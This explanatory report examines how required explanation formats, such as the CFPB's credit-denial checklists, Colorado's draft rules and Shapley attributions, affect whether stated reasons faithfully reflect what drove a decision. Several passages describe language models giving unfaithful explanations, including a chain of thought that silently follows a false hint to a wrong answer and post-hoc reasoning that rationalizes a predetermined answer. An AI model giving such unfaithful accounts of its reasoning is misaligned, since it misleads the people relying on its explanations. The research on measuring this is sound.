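# Required explanation formats and the faithfulness of AI-stated reasons

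## What is a required explanation format, and when is a stated reason faithful?

A required explanation format is any rule about the form that the reasons for a decision must take, such as a checklist, a letter with blanks, a limit on the number of reasons, or a data record with fixed fields. Laws, company policies and software all impose such rules. For example, a US lender that denies credit has to send the applicant an adverse action notice with the main reasons for the denial, and may use a printed checklist to do it. Formats make explanations short and easy to compare, but they may also cause the stated reasons to differ from whatever produced the decision, and someone who reads only the notice would have no way to tell.

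In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used a loan application from a set of German credit records of the 1970s. The applicant wanted 5,096 marks over 48 months. A statistical model put the probability of bad credit risk at 70%, above the 25% at which it recommends denial. The researchers calculated attributions, numbers that show each input's share in a model's score. They gave the three largest, along with the applicant's details, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model (a program that generates text). The resulting letter listed the length of the loan as the strongest reason, since approved applicants asked for about 18 months on average, followed by a checking account balance between 0 and 200 marks. According to the letter, the applicant's credit history had helped a little.

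Suppose the lender had to explain the same denial on form C-1, a sample notice from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance. The form, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, has checkboxes for 23 printed reasons and a line for "Other". None of the 23 mentions the length of the loan or the balance of a bank account, so a careful clerk would write both on the "Other" line. But a clerk in a hurry might tick "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as the closest match, and the applicant would then look for a higher salary instead of asking for a shorter loan. The CFPB's notes to the form rule out "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed", though explainers may not follow them.

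### Faithful, plausible, correct, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately a stated reason reflects what drove a particular decision. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two. This is easy to do, as in the loan letter, in which a low balance "signals limited financial cushion". The attribution behind that sentence shows only that the balance moved the score towards denial by a certain amount. A loan officer might mention a limited cushion, but the calculation neither supports nor contradicts that explanation.

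Reading an explanation carefully does little to show whether it is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation would not need the explanation, so readers' ratings measure plausibility. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation loses something by simplifying the process it describes, so nearly every explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no test. Asking how much a given explanation loses is more useful.

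Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the decision was right. If the credit model puts far too much weight on loan length and rejects people who would have repaid, a letter that gives loan length as the reason is still faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even a good argument for the right answer is unfaithful if the model reached that answer some other way.

A faithful reason also may not be useful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars admission. A notice that cites only the assets gives a true reason, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will deny it again because of the home. The notice does not provide recourse, meaning a change the family could make that would reverse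 the decision.

### Omission and unsound citation

A stated reason can be checked against the factors that drove the decision. A feature of the case is a driving factor if changing it changes the decision or its score. An explanation can go wrong by omission, leaving out a driving factor, or by unsound citation, giving as a reason a feature that did not drive the decision.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, define the same two properties using sets. Let C(x) be the set of facts in a case x, and let cr(E) be the facts in C(x) that an explanation E credits with influence. The explanation is complete if no fact outside cr(E) affected the answer, and sound if every fact in cr(E) did. Suppose a language model picks between two candidates for a nursing job, and swapping their genders would reverse the pick. An explanation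 that cites only skills is incomplete because it omits gender. If swapping the candidates' skills would not change the pick, the explanation is also unsound.

The two errors trade off against each other. An explainer who lists every fact in the file omits nothing but cites many facts that made no difference. Luo and colleagues' definition is also strict, because it counts any effect, however small. Nearly every input to a credit model may move the score a little, so by that definition almost any short notice omits something. A workable test needs a threshold for how large an effect must be before leaving it out counts as an omission, and the measured omission rate will depend on that threshold.

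### What "drove the decision" means

Stated reasons for automated decisions can come from a calculation on a scoring model, from a language model that explains an answer after giving it, or from the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The loan letter is a hybrid, since a language model retold a calculation. The meaning of "a factor drives the decision" depends on the source of the stated reason.

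A scoring model is the easiest to examine. Write s(x) for the applicant's score and pick a reference applicant, say someone who barely qualified. Give the applicant the reference value on one factor j, leave everything else alone, and run the model again. The effect of the factor is

effect of j = s(x) − s(x with j set to the reference value).

The answer doesn't require guessing, but it depends on whom the applicant is compared with. A 48-month loan term stands out compared with the average approved applicant's, but not compared with that of someone else who asked for 48 months.

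Whether a stated reason is faithful also depends on how one treats factors that act together. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the example of an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. Delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common attribution method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

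According to Shanklin and colleagues, that notice can't be judged faithful or unfaithful until someone specifies what it claims. It might claim that these factors carry the largest shares of the score, that the score would fall furthest without them, or that they would be enough for a denial by themselves. The public housing case illustrates the same point. Each fact there is enough for the decision by itself, so changing only one doesn't change the outcome. A test that varied facts one at a time would find no driving factor, so the test would have to change them together.

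Language models usually have no formula to inspect, and they can answer the same question differently on different runs. A post-hoc explanation, which the model produces after the decision, may describe a process that never took place. Researchers can still run an intervention test, in which they change one factor in the input, hold the rest fixed, and observe whether the decision changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses such tests to measure faithfulness. The researchers collect repeated answers to the original question and to versions with one concept altered. The concept's effect is the average divergence between the two distributions of answers, so a driving factor in this sense changes how likely an answer is but need not flip it. They then estimate how often the model's explanations imply that each concept mattered. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation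 between these rates and the effects across the question's concepts.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that tests of this kind compare outputs with other outputs, so they measure a model's consistency with itself and don't examine the process inside the network. That seems right, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise treats every available test as a proxy with its own assumptions. But the objection matters less for a notice to a denied applicant, who wants to know which facts in the file affected the decision. An intervention test can show that without examining the network's internals.

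A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can help cause it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish a path that runs from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer from a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning. They ask for three properties: the reasoning should largely determine the answer, the prompt should add almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known, and changing the reasoning should change the answer. Testing the third property requires a further intervention, on the text of the reasoning.

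Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a simple case. A model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, which is 30, but the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32. If the model goes through the geometry correctly and then answers 32 without mentioning the hint, the hint drove the answer and the geometry did not. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that rationalize a predetermined answer, even though they come first on the page. (Barez and colleagues also want reasoning to be "sound", but they mean that it should follow correct standards of inference, which has nothing to do with unsound citation as defined above.)

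### Four kinds of format

A closed list, or reason list, makes the explainer choose from a fixed set of reasons. The danger is that none of them fits, as with the 48-month loan. If the list has an "Other" line, the explainer can choose that. Otherwise the explainer has to leave out the true reason, and ticking the nearest box also gives a false one.

A template fixes the wording and leaves slots to complete. Form C-2, also from the CFPB, is a letter of this type. One of its stock phrases is that the applicant's credit history "of making payments on time was not satisfactory". Form C-1 has separate boxes for delinquent debts, collection actions, garnishment, foreclosure and bankruptcy, but in the letter all five would most likely fall under that one phrase, which is too broad. Lists can also be too broad. In the CFPB's own example, a lender that considers only references from banks should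 write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would also cover the finance companies it disregards. Broad reasons are hard to score because they are not false and do not entirely omit the factor, yet the applicant cannot identify the factor from them. Anyone measuring faithfulness therefore has to decide in advance how specific a reason must be.

A limit on the number of reasons can leave a notice incomplete even when its wording is perfect. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets no fixed number for credit denials but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A separate disclosure about the credit score covers up to four key factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Leaving out the remaining factors matters little when a few dominate. But if eight matter about equally, a notice with four reasons omits half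 of them, and tiny differences in the score determine which half. How much a notice covers also depends on what counts as one reason, since several measures of payment history might be combined into one reason or listed separately and use up the whole limit.

An enforced data schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must contain, which software applies to everything the explainer produces. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool for teaching argumentative writing that constrains a language model during generation, so that it can only produce a record with all eight required fields. Four fields hold questions for the student and must contain text. The other four hold excerpts to anchor those questions, and the designers allowed these to be null so that the model could decline to give one. Otherwise, the model would have to fill a field even when nothing belonged in it. For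 example, a hypothetical schema for loan denials with four compulsory text fields would produce four reasons even when only two factors drove the denial, and nothing in the record would mark the extra reasons as unsound citations. Paper forms can create a similar but milder pressure, because an empty line looks like an oversight. Form C-1, for instance, has four blank lines under its heading for key factors.

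### Existing unfaithfulness and the format effect

Suppose an auditor goes through a pile of ticked forms and finds that half of the driving factors are missing. It would be natural to blame the form, and possibly wrong. People and language models also omit and invent reasons when nobody imposes a format on them. The comparison that matters is with a free-form explanation, one in the explainer's own words with no list or template. If F stands for faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, the whole gap between stated reasons and causes has two parts:

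1 − F(required) = [1 − F(free)] + [F(free) − F(required)].

The first bracket is the unfaithfulness that exists without the format, and the second is the unfaithfulness the format adds. The format effect is the change in faithfulness from free form to the required format, F(required) − F(free), so a harmful format has a negative effect. Suppose four factors drove a denial, and a free letter names three of them while a ticked form names two. Measured as the share of driving factors named, faithfulness falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The form's total shortfall is 0.5, of which the format accounts for 0.25. The effect could also be positive, if a printed box reminded a clerk of a factor they would have left out of a free letter. A format might prevent omissions while causing unsound citations, and a single score could hide both changes, so it is safer to count them separately.

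Comparing two explanation formats requires both explanations to concern the same decision. Lenders that use checklists may have different models and applicants from lenders that write letters, and may take more or less care, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the format. If a language model has to give its decision and its formatted reasons in one response, the format may change the decision, and the two explanations would then describe decisions driven by different factors. For post-hoc explanations, the solution is to settle the decision first and then have it explained once in each format. This is not possible for a chain of thought, because the reasoning helps to produce the answer, so imposing a format on it is already an intervention on the decision.

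By this standard, the loan letter is a poor baseline for form C-1 because it also follows a required format. Van den Bulck and colleagues instructed the language model to cover the top three factors and suggest what the applicant should do next, in no more than 250 words and without bullet points. A true baseline would explain the same denial without those instructions.

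## What reasons does the law require, and in what form?

In the United States, the duty to explain a credit denial comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave rejected applicants the right to a statement of reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) notes that a federal appeals court later described this right as perhaps the most significant of the 1976 changes.

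Congress and the courts expected the notice to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. They also expected it to help applicants improve their credit standing or point out mistakes in the information the lender used. Congress also hoped it would increase competition among lenders.

All of this assumes that the stated reasons are faithful. An applicant who gets a false reason may spend a year fixing the wrong thing, and will probably overlook an error in the information that mattered. Deterrence is even less certain, because a lender that rejected someone for their religion is unlikely to write that on the form. The notice deters such a lender only if somebody can compare the stated reasons with the decision.

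### What Regulation B requires

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the CFPB's rule under the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. It also requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, which is true of almost everyone a scoring model rejects.

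The lender may also withhold the reasons at first and tell the applicant how to ask for them. The CFPB's sample letter, form C-5, gives the applicant 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days to reply. The reasons could therefore arrive three months later, and their accuracy would depend on what the lender recorded at the time of the denial.

The CFPB's official commentary forbids both unsound citation and omission, though not in those words. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors the system scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason. The commentary also requires faithful reasons even when they seem implausible. A lender that denied a loan partly because of the age of the applicant's car must write "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

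The standard is looser than it appears, because the regulation doesn't define how much a factor must contribute to be "principal" and lets lenders choose among several methods of picking the reasons, which can produce different lists for the same applicant. For decisions made by people, the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A loan officer might review ten items but base the decision on only one. Only that one should count as "principal", but an auditor can't check this by rerunning the officer's judgment with one fact changed, as they could with a scoring model.

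Many lenders combine a scoring model with an officer's review, and the commentary then requires the reasons to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring model but an officer denies the application after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the model scored some of the same facts. If the score falls between the ranges for approval and denial and the officer then rejects the application, the reasons must come from both stages. The CFPB's advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help still applies to the combined total, so the lender may have to choose four reasons from the two stages.

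The rule also doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most readers could guess that the period was too short, but an applicant given "age of automobile" can't tell whether the car was too old or too new, or what age would have been acceptable. A reason like this can be faithful without telling the applicant what to change to get a different decision.

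### A checklist and a warning against using it badly

Lenders may design their own notices instead of using the CFPB's checklist. One of the CFPB's own samples, form C-4, has no checklist, only a blank after "for the following reason(s)". Using the samples is legally safer because proper use of forms C-1 to C-4 satisfies the duty to state reasons, whereas a lender that writes its own notice must judge whether the wording is specific enough.

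But this protection applies only if the lender uses the form properly. The 23 printed reasons on form C-1 include only some of the factors that lenders most commonly consider. A lender that often relies on another factor should add it to the list or replace one of the printed reasons with it. It can use "Other" for a factor it relies on only occasionally. Ticking the closest printed reason is not enough if the lender didn't use that factor, as the loan example in the previous section showed.

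The law gives lenders a list of reasons to tick but forbids ticking one that isn't the real reason. These rules are consistent, but ticking a box is easier for a busy lender because it takes a second and the regulator supplies the wording. To use the open field, the lender has to work out what the model did, describe it, and risk getting the description wrong. Applicants usually can't tell whether the lender did this work, so they are unlikely to complain unless the ticked reason is obviously wrong, such as "no credit file" for someone with three credit cards.

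The first box on the form reads "Credit application incomplete". The commentary lets a lender give this reason only if it lacked enough information to decide. If it had enough and decided against the applicant, it must give the real reasons, and the missing information doesn't count as one. Almost any application has something missing, so without this rule a clerk could tick the same harmless box for nearly everyone.

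The advice about four reasons creates a similar difficulty when, say, six factors contributed about equally to a denial. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, but the lender can follow both the rule and the advice by deciding that only four of the six were principal, which means choosing the main reasons to fit the expected length of the notice.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, adds another list to the same notice. If the lender used a credit score from a credit bureau (a company that collects people's borrowing records), it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. Those factors explain the bureau's score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so the CFPB doesn't accept them as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. In the German loan case, the 48-month term counted most against the applicant,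 but a bureau's key factors could not have included it because a bureau works from past borrowing and never sees the loan application. An applicant who receives both lists on one page could still easily take them for a single explanation.

### The CFPB's guidance on AI, and its withdrawal

The Federal Reserve Board wrote most of these rules when scoring systems were simpler, and the CFPB took them over in 2011. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a denial even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons, and that not understanding one's own model is no defense. In practice, this meant that a lender shouldn't use a model it can't explain.

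In a footnote, the CFPB addressed the usual workaround, which is to run a separate method that explains the model after the fact. It noted that such methods only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. Researchers have the same concern about post-hoc explanations, but a lender who ignores it could break the law.

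The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist directly. The CFPB thought that if an algorithm rejected an applicant because of their profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be a lawful reason, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it predicts future income. A lender can make an unsound citation like this without any intent to deceive, because its theory about why profession matters is sensible and the checklist includes insufficient income but not profession.

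In the second example, a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" is probably too broad a reason to give, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or the goods. The circular cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of reducing credit lines over purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. "Purchasing history" would have been accurate in such a case, but a customer could read it without realizing which purchases had led to the cut.

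The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circulars were statements of policy and created no duties of their own. Their central points came from the Act, Regulation B, the official commentary and the notes to the sample forms, which the withdrawal did not repeal. Lenders must still give specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors they used, and they still may not substitute the closest reason on a sample form.

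Lenders and applicants lost the CFPB's account of how those rules apply to modern models. A lender that writes "income insufficient" when the actual reason is the applicant's profession can now argue that the phrase is close enough without having to address the CFPB's contrary example. I expect that argument to fail under the text of the rule, but the text alone leaves more room for it.

The CFPB also issued a final rule amending Regulation B in April 2026. The November 2025 proposal for the rule covered disparate impact (policies that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group), statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, but did not include changes to the notices. CustomsMobile, a website that copies federal regulations, still showed form C-1 as of its last check for updates on 24 August 2026. The amendment therefore seems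 to have left the sample forms in place, although an unofficial copy isn't conclusive.

### Colorado extends the duty beyond credit

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the new law covers decisions about lending, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance and essential government services. It applies when the output of an automated system "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. If the outcome is bad for the consumer, the organization that used the system must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language.

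The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required that description to state the principal reasons accurately and specifically, and to be provided within 30 days. An organization that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be out of compliance. The CFPB had taken essentially the same position in 2022 and withdrawn it three years later, but the Colorado draft applied it to many more kinds of decision.

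The draft went further than Regulation B in some respects. If a principal reason was an inference about the person, the organization had to identify the inference and the data behind it, and if the reason was a score, it had to disclose the score. In one example, a landlord doubles a tenant's security deposit because a system rated the tenant's risk of future property damage at 82 out of 100. The notice would have to give that number and explain that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score.

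In other respects the draft was surprisingly lenient. It treated categories of data such as "credit score and length of employment" and "health condition information" as specific enough. By the standard of the CFPB's night club example, "health condition information" is much too broad. A person who learns only that an insurer relied on health information doesn't know which condition counted, and so can't tell whether the insurer's record of it is wrong. The separate rule on scores may fill part of the gap for credit scores, since it requires the organization to identify the underlying data.

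Another problem is the draft's sample wording. In one sample, a system offers a student half of a full-tuition scholarship "based on" the student's income, bank statements and high school grades. The sample letter then gives all three as the principal reasons. If the student's grades were excellent and only the family's income reduced the award, citing the grades would be wrong and might lead the student to try to improve them. An organization that copied this approach could give every applicant the same reasons without examining any decision.

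The Colorado rules would also change less for credit denials than for other decisions. Under the draft, a lender that already sends the federal notice within 30 days only has to add information about the automated system and the consumer's rights. It doesn't need to write separate reasons, so form C-1 could still serve as the statement of reasons. A bank that uses an automated system to send a delinquent card account to collections, and sends no federal notice, would have to write a full Colorado disclosure.

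California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day and rely more on consumers to request explanations. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a consumer who asks can learn how the system processed their information, including its parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. This could reveal more than a short list of reasons, but only to people who know to ask and can interpret the answer.

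The department followed the August text with an interim draft on 6 October. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the department had adopted final rules. The final rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, and they set out when a company may refuse a request for human review. The wording on principal reasons may have changed between August and adoption, so the examples above are evidence of what the department was willing to accept at the drafting stage.

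*Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189* notes that violations count as deceptive trade practices, which the Attorney General pursues, and that consumers can't sue under the Act. In a letter accompanying the interim draft, the department said that the Attorney General would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organizations come into compliance. A wrong reason given carelessly by a lender or landlord is unlikely to meet that description, so the accuracy rule may at first have little force against the ordinary errors that a checklist encourages.

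### How specific is too specific?

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to several parts of the interim draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). It opposed a requirement to name each source of personal data, down to the individual data broker, school or employer, arguing that many organizations get data through chains of vendors and can't trace it all. It preferred categories such as "public records". The Chamber also wanted to withhold the scores themselves, because a competitor or fraudster might use them to work out how a model operates.

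The point about vendors has some merit, since a lender can't name a source it has never heard of. But the lender chose to rely on that data, and a consumer who sees only "public records" can't discover that the court record belongs to someone else with the same name. The worry about scores seems weaker for one person's notice, because a single score reveals little about a model, although thousands together might reveal a good deal. Federal law already requires lenders to disclose the credit scores they use, though these usually come from outside companies, not the lender's own model.

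Crenshaw's more interesting objection concerned causation. The interim draft presumed that a system had influenced a decision if the person deciding had reviewed its output and the output agreed with the outcome. A careful reviewer might reach the same conclusion independently, and the organization would then have to rebut the presumption. In this report's terms, an output that agrees with a decision isn't necessarily a driving factor. That depends on what the reviewer would have decided without it. The department evidently presumed influence because outsiders can't observe this, and the draft let organizations rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Placing the burden on the organization seems reasonable, since only it could keep such evidence. But some notices may then attribute influence to a system that had none.

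Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that banks and technology companies had more practical concerns about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare. The provision accepting federal credit notices, at least in its August form, removes much of the conflict for credit denials.

Consumer groups thought the rules required too little. EPIC, a privacy organization, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling the draft a positive step that still left organizations ways to evade responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed a comment in October, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, arguing that a right to human review is of little use unless people can identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. An applicant given the reasons "credit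 score and length of employment" could check the employment dates, but would not know whether four years was too short or whether the job had mattered much.

### The European approach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, rather than to a list of reasons. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's creditworthiness too low.

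The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would satisfy this. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is close to an intervention test, and it would give the customer an idea of how much a factor mattered and in which direction, which "length of residence" on a US notice does not. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

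Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when a decision relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision. This term is similar to the American "principal reasons", and it also leaves open how much an element must contribute to count as a main one. But Article 86 has no checklist or suggested number of reasons, so an organization that wants a standard form will have to write its own.

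## How do a credit model's factors become the reasons on the notice?

US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a denial, but a scoring model produces only a number. To get reasons from it, a lender picks a reference applicant and divides the difference between that applicant's score and the denied applicant's score among the model's inputs. It then groups the inputs into factors that an applicant might recognize, ranks the factors, and matches the top few to the wording on its list of reasons. Regulation B doesn't strictly require lenders to limit the number of reasons or to use a list, though they usually give no more than four reasons. Lenders also choose how to carry out the other steps, and those choices can change which reasons an applicant sees.

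Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure for most of these steps in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

### The score and the reference applicant

The procedure starts from a model that estimates each applicant's probability of default, p. The lender denies anyone whose p is above a threshold. Nair and colleagues work with the log-odds of default,

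f(x) = ln[p(x) / (1 − p(x))],

because lenders typically fit their models on this scale. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, a probability of 25% has log-odds of about −1.10, and higher values mean more risk.

Some denials come from a separate rule rather than the model's score. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that refuses everyone with a bankruptcy on file. Attributions describe only the score, so a lender that takes all its reasons from them will leave that rule off the notice.

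A denial notice explains why the lender denied someone instead of approving them, so the calculation needs an approved applicant for comparison. The choice of comparison applicant can determine which reason comes first. Suppose a simple model adds 0.3 to the log-odds of default for each recent credit inquiry (a lender's request for someone's credit record) and subtracts 0.2 for each year of credit history. The lender denies an applicant with three inquiries and four years of history. Compared with someone who barely qualified, with no inquiries and six years of history, the inquiries account for 0.9 of the difference and the short history for 0.4. Compared with an ideal customer who has no inquiries and 15 years of history, the inquiries still account for 0.9, but the short history accounts for 2.2 and becomes the main reason.

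Nair and colleagues say lenders commonly set the reference at or near the best value of each input. They suggest a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider using the approved profile closest to the applicant, which would show the smallest changes needed for approval. But that profile differs between applicants, which makes it harder to explain to customers, and it depends on the lender's estimate of the approval boundary.

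Their illustration uses simulated credit card data and compares applicants with a favorable reference, set at the 75th percentile of each input, whose default probability is 1.6%. One applicant is denied with a default probability of 29.4%, above the 25% threshold. The applicant's log-odds are 3.24 above the reference, but a reduction of only 0.22 would have been enough for approval. The procedure therefore divides up a gap almost 15 times as large as the one between this applicant and approval, attributing 1.93 to a short credit history and 1.01 to inquiries in the past year. Fixing either one would probably have reversed the decision, but an applicant couldn't tell that from a notice that listed both.

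Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short. The official commentary to Regulation B suggests two methods for selecting reasons. One fits this argument because it compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants, which can be a poor choice. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018), a lending model gave the average applicant a 59% probability of being high risk and an applicant with no credit history a probability of almost 100%. The model would have turned down both, so comparing a denied applicant with either one can't explain the denial.

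### Dividing up the difference

Dividing the model's output among its inputs is easy if each input affects the log-odds separately. In a linear model, an input with coefficient b contributes b times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. The division is harder when inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

The Shapley value offers a way to share out an interaction. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among the players, and Baseline Shapley applies it to a comparison with one reference applicant. Start with the reference applicant and switch the inputs one at a time to the denied applicant's values, recording how much each switch changes the log-odds. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. With K inputs, the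 attribution to input j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. f(S) is the log-odds of a hybrid applicant with the denied applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before j.

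In the example from Shanklin and colleagues in the first section, a short credit history and high utilization (heavy use of available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only together. Whichever of the two switches second adds the full 4, and each is second in half of the orders, so each gets an attribution of 2. Delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5 because they add those amounts in every order.

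The attributions always add up to the full difference in log-odds, here 9.5. This makes the method look more authoritative than it is. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that an exact total doesn't show that the lender chose an appropriate reference.

Some of the hybrids also describe people who couldn't exist. If a model has one input for the number of late accounts and another for the amount past due, one hybrid will have a past-due amount but no late accounts. The training data included no such people, so the model's scores for them are unreliable, and those scores go into the attributions. The number of hybrids doubles with every input. Ten inputs require 1,024 scores and 20 require about a million, which Nair and colleagues consider feasible, but a model with hundreds of inputs needs an approximation. To solve both problems, they combine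 closely related inputs and treat each group as a single input.

### Grouping and the cut-off

Grouping can change the ranking, as it does for another applicant in the Wells Fargo illustration, whose default probability is 85.8%. The table shows the attributions with the ten inputs treated separately and then combined into five groups.

| Factor | Separate inputs | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.85 (accounts 30 days late), 1.71 (amount past due), 0.98 (accounts 60 days late) | 4.48 |
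| Credit age | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Balances | 0.03, −0.20 | −0.33 |
| Utilization | −0.001, −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Inquiries | 0, 0 | 0 |

With separate inputs, a notice limited to two reasons would list late accounts and the amount past due, which are nearly the same problem, and omit credit age. With grouped inputs, it would list delinquency and credit age, which helps this applicant because they are two different problems.

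The grouped values differ from the sums of the separate ones. The values for the three delinquency inputs add up to 4.55, but the group's value is 4.48. The value for credit age rises from 1.57 to 1.79, even though credit age was never part of a group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns that lenders can't, in general, get a group's value by adding up the standard software's attributions for single inputs. A lender that does so might put close factors in the wrong order.

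In the example with the short history and high utilization, a two-reason notice based on separate factors names delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either the short history or the utilization would remove the whole 4. An applicant who needed a reduction of 3.5 for approval could get it by correcting the utilization alone, but not by correcting delinquency alone. Shanklin and colleagues add that if the utilization figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

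Their example can be extended to forms with different categories, which they do not consider. Suppose the form has one category, "length and use of credit", that covers both interacting factors. Baseline Shapley then treats them as one input, which adds 4 in every order. The merged category ranks first, and inquiries drop off the notice. Suppose instead that the form splits delinquency into late card payments and late loan payments, and each contributes 1.5.

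| Categories on the form | Ranking | Notice with two reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate factors | Delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5, short history 2, utilization 2 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Short history and utilization merged | Length and use of credit 4, delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5 | Length and use of credit, delinquency |
| Delinquency split in two | Inquiries 2.5, short history 2, utilization 2, late cards 1.5, late loans 1.5 | Inquiries, then short history or utilization |

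The three rows have the same model, applicant and decision and differ only in their categories, yet every factor is missing from at least one notice. Splitting a factor can give it too much space or none, depending on the size of the pieces. Delinquency has the largest attribution in the first row but disappears from the third because neither half is large enough to be listed. But in the Wells Fargo illustration, splitting delinquency let it take both places.

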